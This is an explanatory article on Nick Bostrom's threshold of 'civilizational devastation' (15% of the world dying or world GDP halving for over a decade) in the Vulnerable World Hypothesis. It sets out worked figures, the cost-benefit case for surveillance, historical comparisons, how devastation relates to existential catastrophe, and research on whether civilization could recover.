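# "Civilizational devastation": the threshold in Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

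## What counts as civilizational devastation?

Civilizational devastation is a threshold for disaster that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in the journal *Global Policy*. A destructive event meets the threshold if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom used the threshold to ask whether some future technology would wreck civilization by default, and what people should be willing to give up to prevent it.

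Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody can put a ball back once it is out. He uses "technology" broadly enough that a scientific idea, an institutional design or an ideology could in principle be a black ball.

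The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is, loosely, the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition is more or less the present world order, and it has three features. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, meaning they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it. The world also has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are involved. Finally, motives vary widely.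 Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice.

The VWH could be true even if devastation never comes, because the world might leave the default condition in time. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

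### The wording of the definition

"Devastation of civilization" could mean various things, and each meaning yields a different hypothesis. Bostrom stipulates that, "except where otherwise specified", the term refers to any "destructive event that is at least as bad as" one of two benchmarks. The first, here called the death criterion, is the death of 15% of the world's population. The second, the GDP criterion, is a fall in global GDP (the total value of what the world produces in a year) of more than 50% that lasts more than a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the alternative to drastic preventive measures would be bad enough to justify them.

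Bostrom's examples of a "destructive event" include damage that builds up over decades, so "event" has to cover long processes as well as things with a date, such as a war or a plague. "Destructive" rules out some changes, such as a 15% fall in the world's population because people chose to have fewer children. Nothing would have been destroyed, and nobody would have died as a result.

Bostrom defines civilizational devastation as an event "at least as bad as" 15% of people dying or output halving, so other kinds of disaster can also count. For example, a disease that left a third of humanity permanently disabled might kill few people and still qualify.

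Because the definition joins its two benchmarks with "or", on a strict reading a disaster of any kind counts if it is at least as bad as the milder benchmark. Bostrom does not say which one is milder. Suppose a decade of halved output is less bad than the death of 15% of humanity. Then a plague that killed 8% of people and left the economy intact would count, provided it was as bad as the slump. If the deaths are less bad, they set the threshold instead. It is simpler to treat the definition as two separate tests, either of which is enough. This gives the same answer as the strict reading for most scenarios, though the two can differ for events near the threshold.

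The phrase "except where otherwise specified" allows for other thresholds, and Bostrom uses a different one for x-VWH, the version of his hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe. His wording is also looser than his definition. He introduces the black ball as something that "destroys" a civilization, and his informal summary of the VWH also describes civilization as "destroyed", but the formal statement requires only devastation. A civilization that lost 15% of its people would be badly damaged but would probably still exist.

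### Devastation in the four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could make the world vulnerable into four types and defines each in terms of civilizational devastation.

A Type-1 vulnerability, or "easy nukes", exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes civilizational devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. If a five-person team needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive and the threshold might not be reached. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the threshold would be reached.

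In a Type-2a vulnerability ("safe first strike"), powerful actors such as states can cause civilization-devastating harm and have incentives to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which both sides could track each other's missile submarines, so whoever struck first would escape retaliation.

In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. No single actor needs the power to cause it alone. Global warming might have been such a case if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and the same emissions brought 15 or 20 degrees of warming.

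In a Type-0 vulnerability, "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden risk, and discovering the technology leads by default to accidental devastation. The name comes from a scenario in which a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter, which is far more destruction than the threshold requires.

The term's meaning varies slightly between types. In Type-2a, it describes harm that an actor is able to cause, and Bostrom also includes actions that only risk such harm. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and had gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, he would class that as Type-2a, with a civilization-devastating harm that is "probabilistic". In Type-1 and Type-2b, the term describes the total harm, and no single contribution has to come anywhere near killing 15% of humanity.

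Many separate attacks can add up to civilizational devastation. This is easy to miss because people tend to picture a black ball as a doomsday device controlled by one person. Bostrom says explicitly that destroying one city does not count as devastating civilization, but hundreds of people who have never met, acting for unrelated reasons, can together cause that much damage. A small residual of destructive people matters because they don't need to coordinate. A plan that required hundreds of them to cooperate would be much harder to carry out.

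### "Easy nukes" in numbers

Bostrom's thought experiment for Type-1 starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but Bostrom supposes that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough. He finds it plausible that hundreds of people would then each destroy at least one city. He does not think one person could devastate civilization alone, because it would still be very hard to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without being caught.

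Destroying hundreds of cities could meet the death criterion, depending on how many people die in each. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reprints a UN projection of 8,300,678,395 people on 1 July 2026. Fifteen percent of that is about 1.245 billion, which would take 1,245 destroyed cities at one million deaths per city, or 415 at three million.

The first of those numbers is larger than the number of available targets. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) counted 33 cities with more than 10 million inhabitants, 49 with between 5 and 10 million, and 429 with between 1 and 5 million, for a total of 511 cities of a million or more. If each of them lost exactly a million people, about 6% of humanity would die.

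Three million deaths per city is also a demanding assumption. The 511 cities together hold about 22% of the world's population, so roughly two-thirds of their inhabitants would have to die to reach 15%. Attackers would need fewer cities if they concentrated on the largest. The 82 cities with more than 5 million inhabitants hold 11.6% of the world's population, and about 135 average cities from the next size class hold the rest of the 15%. Bombs that killed everyone in these roughly 220 cities would meet the death criterion directly. But real attackers would be uncoordinated, would often strike where they lived, and would leave survivors. A million deaths in each of 300 cities would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would kill 3.6% of the world's population, less than a quarter of the threshold.

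Bostrom's "hundreds" would therefore meet the death criterion directly only under severe assumptions. Otherwise, the remaining deaths would have to come from what follows the explosions. In the version of the aftermath he calls optimistic, people flee urban areas, fallout ruins many places, and governments eliminate the use of electricity and glass by threatening on-the-spot execution. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, bringing famine and pestilence. Famine could add hundreds of millions of deaths. The GDP criterion looks more likely to be met than the death criterion, because even without famine, a world that had abandoned its cities and given up electricity would probably produce less than half of what it does now, and it could not relax the ban while the bomb remained easy to make.

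Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom uses a much larger number of attackers. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. One in a million is now about 8,300 people, whereas five hundred attackers would be about one person in 17 million. If everyone had the same independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming an attacker, the total would almost certainly fall within a few hundred of 8,300. This is what Bostrom means when he appeals to the law of large numbers. The chances would not really be independent, because one attack would give other people the idea, as Bostrom also expects.

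With 8,300 attackers, each would have to kill 150,000 people on average for deaths to reach 15% of the world's population. That average is the same for any population size, because the number of attackers is taken to be one in a million people. UN DESA counts 12,140 cities with an average population of about 300,000, so killing half the people in an average city would be enough. Some attackers would fail, many would pick the same targets, and evacuation would empty cities after the first weeks. But the residual might also be several times larger than one in a million. With this many attackers, the blasts alone could meet the death criterion, which they mostly couldn't if only a few hundred cities were hit.

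### Time, mixed harms and the economic baseline

Bostrom specifies a duration for the GDP criterion but not for the death criterion. This hardly matters for a nuclear war, but it matters a good deal for Type-2b, where the harm might take a century to build up. The UN projects that the world's population will grow by about 69 million in 2026. If a technology caused that many extra deaths every year, the toll would reach the threshold of 1.245 billion in 18 years, and the population would not grow during that time, other things equal. It seems right to call that devastation. But with no time limit, a technology that caused five million extra deaths a year would also reach the threshold, in about 250 years, and few people would call that the devastation of civilization. Some time limit or minimum rate appears to be necessary, but Bostrom doesn't give one, so readers would have to add their own.

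The definition is also hard to apply to events that combine deaths with economic loss. Suppose a war kills 10% of humanity and cuts world output by 40% for twelve years. If the two benchmarks are separate tests, the war does not qualify, because it meets neither. But it reaches two-thirds of the benchmark for deaths and four-fifths of the one for output, so someone who takes "at least as bad as" seriously would probably include it. Adding the fractions would overstate the harm, because part of the fall in output results from the deaths and would be counted twice. Combining the two losses requires a rate of exchange between lives and income, which Bostrom does not offer.

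A 50% reduction in GDP could be measured from its level just before the disaster or from the level it would have reached without the disaster. After a decade, these baselines can differ considerably. If the world economy would otherwise have kept growing at 3% a year, it would have reached 134% of its pre-disaster level after ten years. An economy at 60% of its pre-disaster level in that year would have lost 40% by the first measure and about 55% by the second, so only the second loss would exceed 50%.

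The duration clause makes the choice of baseline matter more. If output dropped at once to 45% of its old level and then grew at the usual 3% a year, it would climb back above half of the old level in under four years, well short of a decade. Measured against the trend, however, output would stay at 45% permanently, because both would grow at the same rate. The trend baseline can also show a "reduction" when output hasn't fallen. An economy that stood still for 24 years would end up at less than half of its 3% trend.

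Bostrom's wording favours measuring the loss from the old level. He writes of a reduction, and his footnote comparing the figure with past slumps is about falls and recoveries in the ordinary sense. The case for measuring from the trend is that the definition depends on how bad an event is, and people normally judge that by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

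## Why did Bostrom set the bar there?

Bostrom chose the threshold to help judge whether staying in the semi-anarchic default condition would have consequences bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. Leaving would mean much more intrusive policing and much stronger global governance, and many people have good reasons to oppose both. A disaster does not have to kill everyone to be worse than these changes, so Bostrom argues that a threshold short of extinction is enough for his purpose.

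Bostrom argues that even people highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably want much more of it if it were "truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction". Similarly, he argues that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

### Weighing devastation against the remedy

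Both illustrations assume that the disaster would happen without the remedy and that the remedy would prevent it. In practice, neither is certain. Bostrom does not write down a formula, but a simple inequality captures the comparison he has in mind. A remedy is worth adopting if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C + R

where p₀ is the probability of devastation if the world stays in the default condition, p₁ is the probability if it adopts the remedy, and H is the harm that devastation would do. C stands for the costs that the remedy is sure to have, and R for the expected harm from new dangers it creates, such as a despotic government that nobody can overthrow.

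Bostrom expects the financial part of C to be small. He calculates that if monitoring one person continuously cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Most of C would therefore be the loss of privacy, freedom and national independence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has a 20% chance of devastation in the default condition and a 5% chance if it adopts strong surveillance and global governance. If H is 1.2 billion deaths, or roughly 15% of the world's population, the remedy prevents 180 million deaths on average. Suppose also that people consider the loss of privacy and independence as bad as 60 million deaths, and that the new institutions have a 4% chance of doing harm as bad as 2 billion deaths, which is equivalent to 80 million deaths on average. The remedy's total expected harm is then equivalent to 140 million deaths, so it is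 worth adopting. If it only reduced the risk from 20% to 10%, it would prevent 120 million deaths on average and would not be worth adopting.

With these costs, a remedy has to reduce the probability of devastation by about 12 percentage points to break even. If the disaster would kill all 8.3 billion people, a reduction of 1.7 points would be enough, even without counting future generations. So a disaster well short of extinction can justify drastic remedies, but only if it is fairly likely and the remedy works fairly well.

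The high probability comes from the VWH, according to which devastation is "extremely likely" in the default condition. Since nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, p₀ depends largely on how probable one thinks it is. Bostrom writes that the strength of his reason for surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to this probability, and so is the left side of the inequality. If the hypothesis is half as probable, the expected benefit is roughly halved, but the costs stay the same. In the example, where the remedy removes three-quarters of the risk, it stops being worthwhile once p₀ falls below about 16%.

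Timing makes the comparison harder. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom concludes that the system might have to exist before anyone can see the danger, so people would have to accept its drawbacks while p₀ was still a guess. He suggests that a state could build the system and leave it mostly unused. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but he admits the system could still make oppression more likely.

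### A higher or lower bar

A lower bar makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy. Any technology that makes the death of 15% of humanity extremely likely also makes the death of at least 1% extremely likely, but the reverse is not true. However, preventing a smaller disaster justifies less sacrifice. One percent of the world's population is 83 million people, so in the example above, even a remedy certain to prevent such a disaster would not be worth the loss of 140 million lives. It might be worth it if disasters of this size kept happening, which may be why Bostrom mentions "occasional" destruction in his surveillance illustration.

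One of Bostrom's guesses gives a rough idea of how much a lower bar raises the chance that a technology qualifies. Suppose a new technology makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. He thinks it may be about equally likely that this person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone. If the five cases are equally likely, the person could kill everyone in one of them and at least a billion people in two. Lowering the bar from everyone to a billion, which is close to the death criterion, therefore doubles the chance that the technology qualifies and cuts the minimum harm to about an eighth. Lowering it again to a hundred million raises the chance only from two in five to three in five and cuts the minimum harm by another factor of ten. These figures are for a single attacker, though, and many attackers could reach the death criterion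 with a much weaker technology.

The bar is also a minimum. Disasters that kill everyone count as civilizational devastation too, so the average harm of qualifying events is greater than the death of 15% of humanity. The example therefore understates the case for the remedy by using 1.2 billion deaths for H.

The level of the bar also affects which dangers deserve the most attention. Bostrom thinks technology is plausibly a greater risk than nature, but he notes that this is less clear for civilizational devastation than for existential catastrophe. He calls even the September 11 attacks "insignificantly small-scale by the standards used in this paper". Debates about surveillance usually concern attacks of that size or smaller, and he regards preventing devastation as a separate reason for surveillance, one those debates have mostly left out.

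### Comparison with past disasters

In a note to the definition, Bostrom compares his two figures with history. He says that the deaths of 15% of the present population would be more than double the combined toll of World War I, the Spanish flu and World War II, as a share of world population. If so, those three disasters together killed less than 7.5%.

The answer depends heavily on the flu's death toll, which estimates put anywhere from about 17 million to 100 million. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) compares these estimates with a world population of about 1.83 billion in 1918. The table below uses the same population for World War I and 2.3 billion for World War II, along with rough, commonly cited death tolls for both wars.

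| Estimates | World War I | Spanish flu | World War II | Combined share | 15% divided by the combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 million (0.8%) | 17.4 million (0.9%) | 50 million (2.2%) | 3.9% | 3.8 |
| Middle | 20 million (1.1%) | 50 million (2.7%) | 65 million (2.8%) | 6.6% | 2.3 |
| High | 22 million (1.2%) | 100 million (5.5%) | 85 million (3.7%) | 10.4% | 1.4 |

Bostrom's "more than double" claim is true for the low and middle estimates but not for the high ones. If the flu killed 100 million people, the claim is false even with the lowest figures for both wars, because the combined share is about 8.5%. With the highest figures for the wars, 50 million flu deaths are just enough to make it false.

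The 100 million figure is an upper limit rather than anyone's best estimate. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the Accounts*, added up estimates from national and regional studies and got a total of about 50 million. They warned that the real toll might be up to twice as high, because many deaths went unrecorded and almost every re-examination of a country's deaths had raised its total.

More recent work from the Dutch health research institute Nivel, *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths*, reports a lower estimate of 15 million deaths in 1918 and 2.5 million in 1919, and calls totals above 25 million unrealistic. This is very hard to reconcile with Johnson and Mueller's figures, which include 18.5 million deaths in India alone. But Bostrom's comparison holds with either estimate, unless the death tolls of the wars were also at the top of their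 range.

He adds that the difference is even bigger in absolute numbers, which is true on any of the estimates. Today the death criterion requires six times as many deaths as the high total of 207 million.

The Black Death may be the closest precedent for the death criterion. History Today's *The Spanish Flu Pandemic* puts its toll at 50 million of Europe's estimated 80 million inhabitants. If the world then had roughly 400 million people, European deaths alone come to about 12% of humanity, and deaths in Asia and North Africa could have brought the total to 15%. Lower estimates have the plague killing a third of Europeans, or about 7% of the world's population. Humanity has therefore come fairly close to the death criterion, and may have met it.

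The GDP criterion has no such precedent in modern records. Bostrom says that world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years, although some models suggest lasting damage to trade. World Bank figures in The Jakarta Post's *Pandemic drives broadest economic collapse in 150 years* (2020) show a contraction of 14.5% from 1930 to 1932, consistent with his estimate, and one of 13.8% in 1945–46, after World War II.

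The pandemic recession of 2020 was much smaller. In June of that year, the World Bank's *COVID-19 to Plunge Global Economy into Worst Recession since World War II* (2020) forecast a fall of 5.2%, and the actual fall was about 3%. A World Bank blog post counts 14 global recessions since 1870, and none came near a 50% fall. To meet the GDP criterion, a slump would have to be more than three times as deep as the Great Depression and last considerably longer. By this measure, the GDP criterion is further outside past experience than the death criterion.

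### Does the argument support these numbers?

Bostrom's argument gives good support for some bar below extinction, since it would be strange to accept a world government to save all of humanity but refuse one that would save half. He presents the 15% and 50% figures as stipulations, and every step of his reasoning would still work if the death criterion were 10% or 25%. The historical note gives readers a sense of scale, but a disaster isn't bad enough to justify mass surveillance just because it is twice as bad as three earlier ones. His 2018 working paper has the same figures and note, so the published version adds no further argument for them.

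The surveillance illustration would fit a lower bar. A disaster that killed everyone in the European Union, about 5% of the world's population, would certainly be "region-wide destruction". Bostrom's discussion of "easy nukes" also suggests that people would accept harsh measures long before the toll reached 15%. He expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support a policy that jailed a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, if this would prevent another attack.

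The world government illustration needs a larger disaster, because a nuclear holocaust could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. This may be the best defence of a bar as high as 15%. Some of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes would require both intense policing and global governance, so a single threshold for the whole paper has to be high enough to justify whichever of the two has the greater downsides. Bostrom does not make this argument, however, and it would still allow a wide range of figures.

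The inequality also leaves out objections based on rights. Some people think constant surveillance of innocent people violates their rights, and that nobody may weigh those rights against expected deaths. Many of them would make an exception to prevent a large enough catastrophe, but they might put the bar well above the point where surveillance is expected to do more good than harm.

### Hanson's doubts

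The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to the working paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he doubted both sides of this comparison. He acknowledged that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. But many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking and other means, and Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these means.

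He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have 2,000 years ago. He added a more careful comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are and found very fast growth up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons scored about the same, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

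The lack of a trend weakens one common reason for thinking that p₀ is high. It is weaker evidence against the VWH itself, because a black ball could arrive without warning. If nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make, a chart of small-group attacks up to 1932 would not have shown the danger. The trend is also relevant mainly to Type-1 vulnerabilities. A "safe first strike" technology would endanger the world through the incentives of powerful states, even if individuals never became more dangerous.

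Hanson also suggests that unlikely, extreme scenarios may be a poor basis for policy, citing the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". More governance saves the world in some extreme scenarios and does the damage in others, and it may be very hard to weigh these against each other. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he mentions a world government that decays or commits "civilizational suicide". In terms of the inequality, R may be as hard to estimate as p₀. Hanson also thinks that existing institutions deal especially badly with extreme scenarios, and he suggests studying the policy response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. If he is right, the remedy would reduce the risk by less than its supporters expect.

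Hanson also objects to how little Bostrom says about the downsides of his remedies. Bostrom explains that they are already well known, but Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new advantages of governance in the far future should look for new disadvantages too. This is a fair criticism of the paper's coverage, but it does not contradict the paper's conclusion. Bostrom writes that he "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments", and warns readers not to take his brevity as a sign that the objections are weak. He claims only that the VWH adds a reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance. Hanson does not reject governance, but suggests that the priority should be to improve it so that people can have more of its benefits without its usual harms.

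## How does devastation relate to existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), published long before his work on the VWH, defined a graver category of disaster. An existential risk threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is an event that does either. Bostrom contrasted these "terminal" risks with "endurable" ones, from which humanity could recover. A conventional world war or a ten-year Nazi-style regime would be endurable in this sense, although he called both extremely horrible.

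Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* refined the wording to "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why "premature" matters. Humanity cannot outlast the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction can be an avoidable catastrophe. She also explains that a definition should not be limited to the human species, because the loss of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if other beings with equally rich lives took our place.

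x-VWH is the version of Bostrom's hypothesis that uses this category. It states that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe occurs by default. It differs from the VWH in more than severity. Whether an event is civilizational devastation depends on how much harm it does, while whether it is existential depends mainly on whether the loss is permanent.

### Comparing cases

| Case | Civilizational devastation? | Existential catastrophe? |
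|---|---|---|
| A pathogen kills everyone, and no other intelligent life replaces humanity | Yes | Yes |
| A war kills 20% of humanity, and civilization recovers | Yes | No |
| A war kills 20% of humanity, and the survivors never regain an advanced civilization | Yes | Yes |
| A tyranny takes over the world with little bloodshed and never ends | Probably, if it makes life much worse | Yes |
| Technology peacefully stops advancing for good | Disputable | Yes |

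Extinction meets the GDP criterion even if nobody dies early. If a chemical made everyone infertile, the last generation could live to old age, but output would fall to zero and stay there.

The two wars kill the same number of people and differ only in what happens afterwards. This makes an existential catastrophe much harder to recognize than devastation. Survivors could count the dead within a few years and check the GDP criterion after about a decade, but they could never be sure that a collapse was permanent. Greaves discusses a similar problem with a world dictatorship that looks permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, nobody living under the dictatorship can know whether it qualifies, because it might still fall.

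She also considers an alternative definition of existential catastrophe, based on the loss of *expected* value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Under this definition, a war that left civilization with only a 10% chance of recovery could be an existential catastrophe when it happened, even if civilization later recovered. The second row of the table assumes that recovery was always likely.

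The last two rows are harder because Bostrom's definition requires a "destructive event". A tyranny at least destroys free institutions, whereas a peaceful halt to technology destroys only what people might have had later. Bostrom's 2013 wording describes a loss of potential as "destruction", and his VWH paper treats "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe. But if "destructive" has its ordinary meaning, stagnation is an existential catastrophe but not devastation.

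It is also unclear whether stagnation meets the GDP criterion, because it does so only if the loss is measured from the growth trend rather than from the old level of output.

x-VWH therefore does not strictly imply the VWH. Suppose some future surveillance technology made a permanent but fairly comfortable dictatorship the default outcome. x-VWH would be true, but the VWH might be false if no technology also made mass death or economic ruin extremely likely.

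### How much do future people count?

The phrase "at least as bad as" makes some of these answers depend on moral values. On a view that counts only people alive today and adds up their welfare, killing a random 15% of them removes about 15% of the welfare they could still expect. A tyranny that made everyone's remaining life 15% worse would do the same total harm, so it could qualify as devastation without killing anyone. Stagnation at today's living standards would qualify only if progress would otherwise have made the rest of these people's lives much better.

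Suppose that future people count equally and that humanity will last another million years, with 100 million births a year, or 100 trillion future people in total. The 1.245 billion deaths in the death criterion equal about one part in 80,000 of that total. If each death counts as the loss of a whole life, a pollutant that shortened every future person's life by nine hours would do as much harm as those deaths, yet it would be odd to call its effect the devastation of civilization.

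The comparison changes again if the 15% loss could itself damage the long-term future. If one such disaster in twenty permanently removed nearly all future value, the expected loss from each disaster would be about 5% of that value. The pollutant would then fall far short of the benchmark, but a permanent tyranny could easily exceed it. For someone who gives future people full weight, losing 15% of humanity would thus be bad mostly because civilization might never recover.

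The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for the importance of future generations. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarizes his argument as saying that losing them all would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people alive. Greaves notes, however, that some theories give less weight to bringing additional happy people into existence, and others give such priority to preventing suffering that extinction might not be bad at all. Some people think extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other animals.

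These disagreements affect her own approach, which resembles Bostrom's. She suggests counting an event as existential if it is at least about as bad as premature human extinction. This works only if extinction is enormously bad, and people who deny that would need another benchmark. The dispute affects Bostrom's benchmarks less, because almost everyone agrees that a billion violent deaths or a decade of ruin would be terrible for the people living through it.

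### Devastated or destroyed?

Bostrom's informal statement of the VWH, in which civilization gets "destroyed", blurs the distinction between the VWH and x-VWH. Summaries that repeat this wording, or describe the VWH as a prediction that technology will wipe out humanity, make it sound like x-VWH.

Confusing devastation with existential catastrophe can lead people to underestimate or overestimate the risk. They might reject the VWH because they think humanity would recover from almost anything, although the hypothesis is compatible with recovery. If the "easy nukes" example persuades them, they might conclude that extinction is likely, when it supports only the claim that hundreds of cities would be destroyed.

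A civilization can be destroyed without its people dying out. Bostrom says that the European inventions that enabled transoceanic conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Many of their societies collapsed, but these peoples have living descendants. Devastation is a lower threshold, which a civilization can meet without being destroyed.

### When devastation becomes permanent

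Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that it leads to an irreversible outcome. Their paper is about AI, but the same accounting works for any cause. If D is civilizational devastation and X is an existential catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(D) × P(X | D) + P(X and not D)

Existential catastrophes include extinction and any other devastation that becomes permanent. They also include outcomes that never involve devastation, such as a peaceful loss of human control over the future.

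They define civilizational collapse as a large and lasting decline in the capacities that sustain global civilization, and they "propose no universal numerical threshold". They argue that neither severity nor duration is enough to make a collapse existential. Two disasters with similar losses could have very different results if one left behind the knowledge and organization needed to rebuild and the other did not. A numerical threshold like Bostrom's can identify a disaster of a certain size, but it is little help in estimating P(X | D).

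Nick Beckstead discussed this probability in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks*, a GiveWell post from around 2015 about the Open Philanthropy Project's grant-making. He called a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people "level 1", and one that causes human extinction "level 2". The death criterion is toward the upper end of level 1, since 300 million deaths would be less than 4% of today's population.

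Beckstead concluded that level 1 and level 2 events posed roughly comparable total risks to the long-term future. Some people focused on the long-term future thought that only level 2 events mattered much, because humanity would recover from anything less. Beckstead agreed that recovery was much more likely than not, but he thought level 1 events were far more probable than extinction for almost every risk, with the possible exception of advanced AI. To illustrate with numbers that are not Beckstead's, if level 1 events were 20 times as likely as extinction, a 5% chance of permanent damage from each would make them just as dangerous to the long-term future.

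He described several ways in which a level 1 event could do permanent harm:

- Scientific progress could stall for so long that another disaster, such as a war with biological weapons, finished off a weakened humanity.
- Survivors could use up the fossil fuels needed to rebuild industry before they found a substitute.
- Scientific culture might never return, leaving civilization stagnant.
- An authoritarian regime could take power during the disorder and use later technology to make its rule permanent.
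- More violent and less careful governments could end up making irreversible decisions about technologies such as AI or geoengineering.

Beckstead's case rests largely on how little we know about what drives progress. Historians do not agree on why the Industrial Revolution happened, so nobody can be confident that a badly damaged world would resume the same kind of progress. He compared humanity to a sapling that has lost 40% of its branches, whose owner knows little about trees and wonders whether it will still grow tall. This uncertainty is a good reason not to set P(X | D) at zero, but it doesn't show whether the probability is 1% or 20%.

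A disaster might also have benefits, such as frightening governments into preparing for worse ones or delaying dangerous technologies until societies were wiser. Beckstead thought the harms were greater, partly because a warning about one danger does little to prepare people for others. The 1918 flu, for example, helped make the case for pandemic preparedness but not for nuclear safety.

### What is known about recovery?

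The researcher Luisa Rodriguez (2020) studied how likely a collapse of civilization would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She considered three disasters:

| Deaths | Other damage | Survivors | Direct extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | 800 million | Very unlikely |
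| 99.99% | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not only when 99.999% to 99.9999% of people die, leaving 80,000 to 8,000 survivors. A catastrophe that just met the death criterion would leave about 7 billion.

Rodriguez estimated that after a disaster that killed half of humanity, leftover food and supplies would last survivors between one and ten years. They could use this time to learn farming and other skills. She estimated that between one and two billion people were already subsistence farmers, and many of them would need less help. As counterevidence, she described European expeditions whose members died in places where local people lived well, because the explorers lacked local knowledge. Members of the Franklin expedition, for example, starved in the Arctic without Inuit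 hunting methods.

Rodriguez also pointed out that survivors would be scattered, so a single drought or epidemic would be unlikely to kill them all. Suppose 8 million people were left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that every group died out would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45%, but she found it implausible that such large groups would almost always die out. The assumption of independence is optimistic, since a nuclear winter would hit many groups at once.

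The deaths of 15% of the world's population might not cause a collapse as she defines it, with nearly all of the world's food, water, power and other critical systems failing for more than six months. Some specialists expected a collapse if half the population or less died, but most of the experts she consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system would fail worldwide at that level if the infrastructure survived.

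Rodriguez's findings suggest that disasters near Bostrom's threshold are very unlikely to cause extinction directly. They give much less information about P(X | D) as a whole, because she left out permanent stagnation, lasting dystopia and a second catastrophe, the routes that worried Beckstead most. It is easier to show that some people would survive than that their descendants would rebuild a free and inventive civilization.

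The Black Death is the best historical evidence on recovery, though it is only one case. Beckstead cited estimates that it killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, which would clearly meet the death criterion. European societies recovered, and Colin Rust, a commenter on the post, noted that surviving peasants gained higher wages and more freedom. Beckstead replied that the rapid scientific and social progress of recent centuries had not yet begun, so the plague could not have interrupted it. Rust also observed that crises cluster. World War I probably worsened the 1918 flu and contributed to World War II, so further crises might disrupt recovery from a devastating event.

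Civilization would have to recover from devastation to have a good long-term future, but returning to the present level of development would not guarantee one. In *Long-term trajectories of human civilization*, Seth Baum and colleagues found it unlikely that civilization could remain broadly as it is now into the distant future. A rebuilt civilization would also have to face the same dangerous technologies again, perhaps with fewer resources.

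### Natural and technological dangers

In note 14 of his paper, Bostrom says it is less clear at the level of devastation that technology is a greater source of danger than nature, but he doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so natural extinction must be very improbable in any one century. That survival doesn't rule out natural disasters that kill 15% of people every thousand years or so, since humanity would have survived those too.

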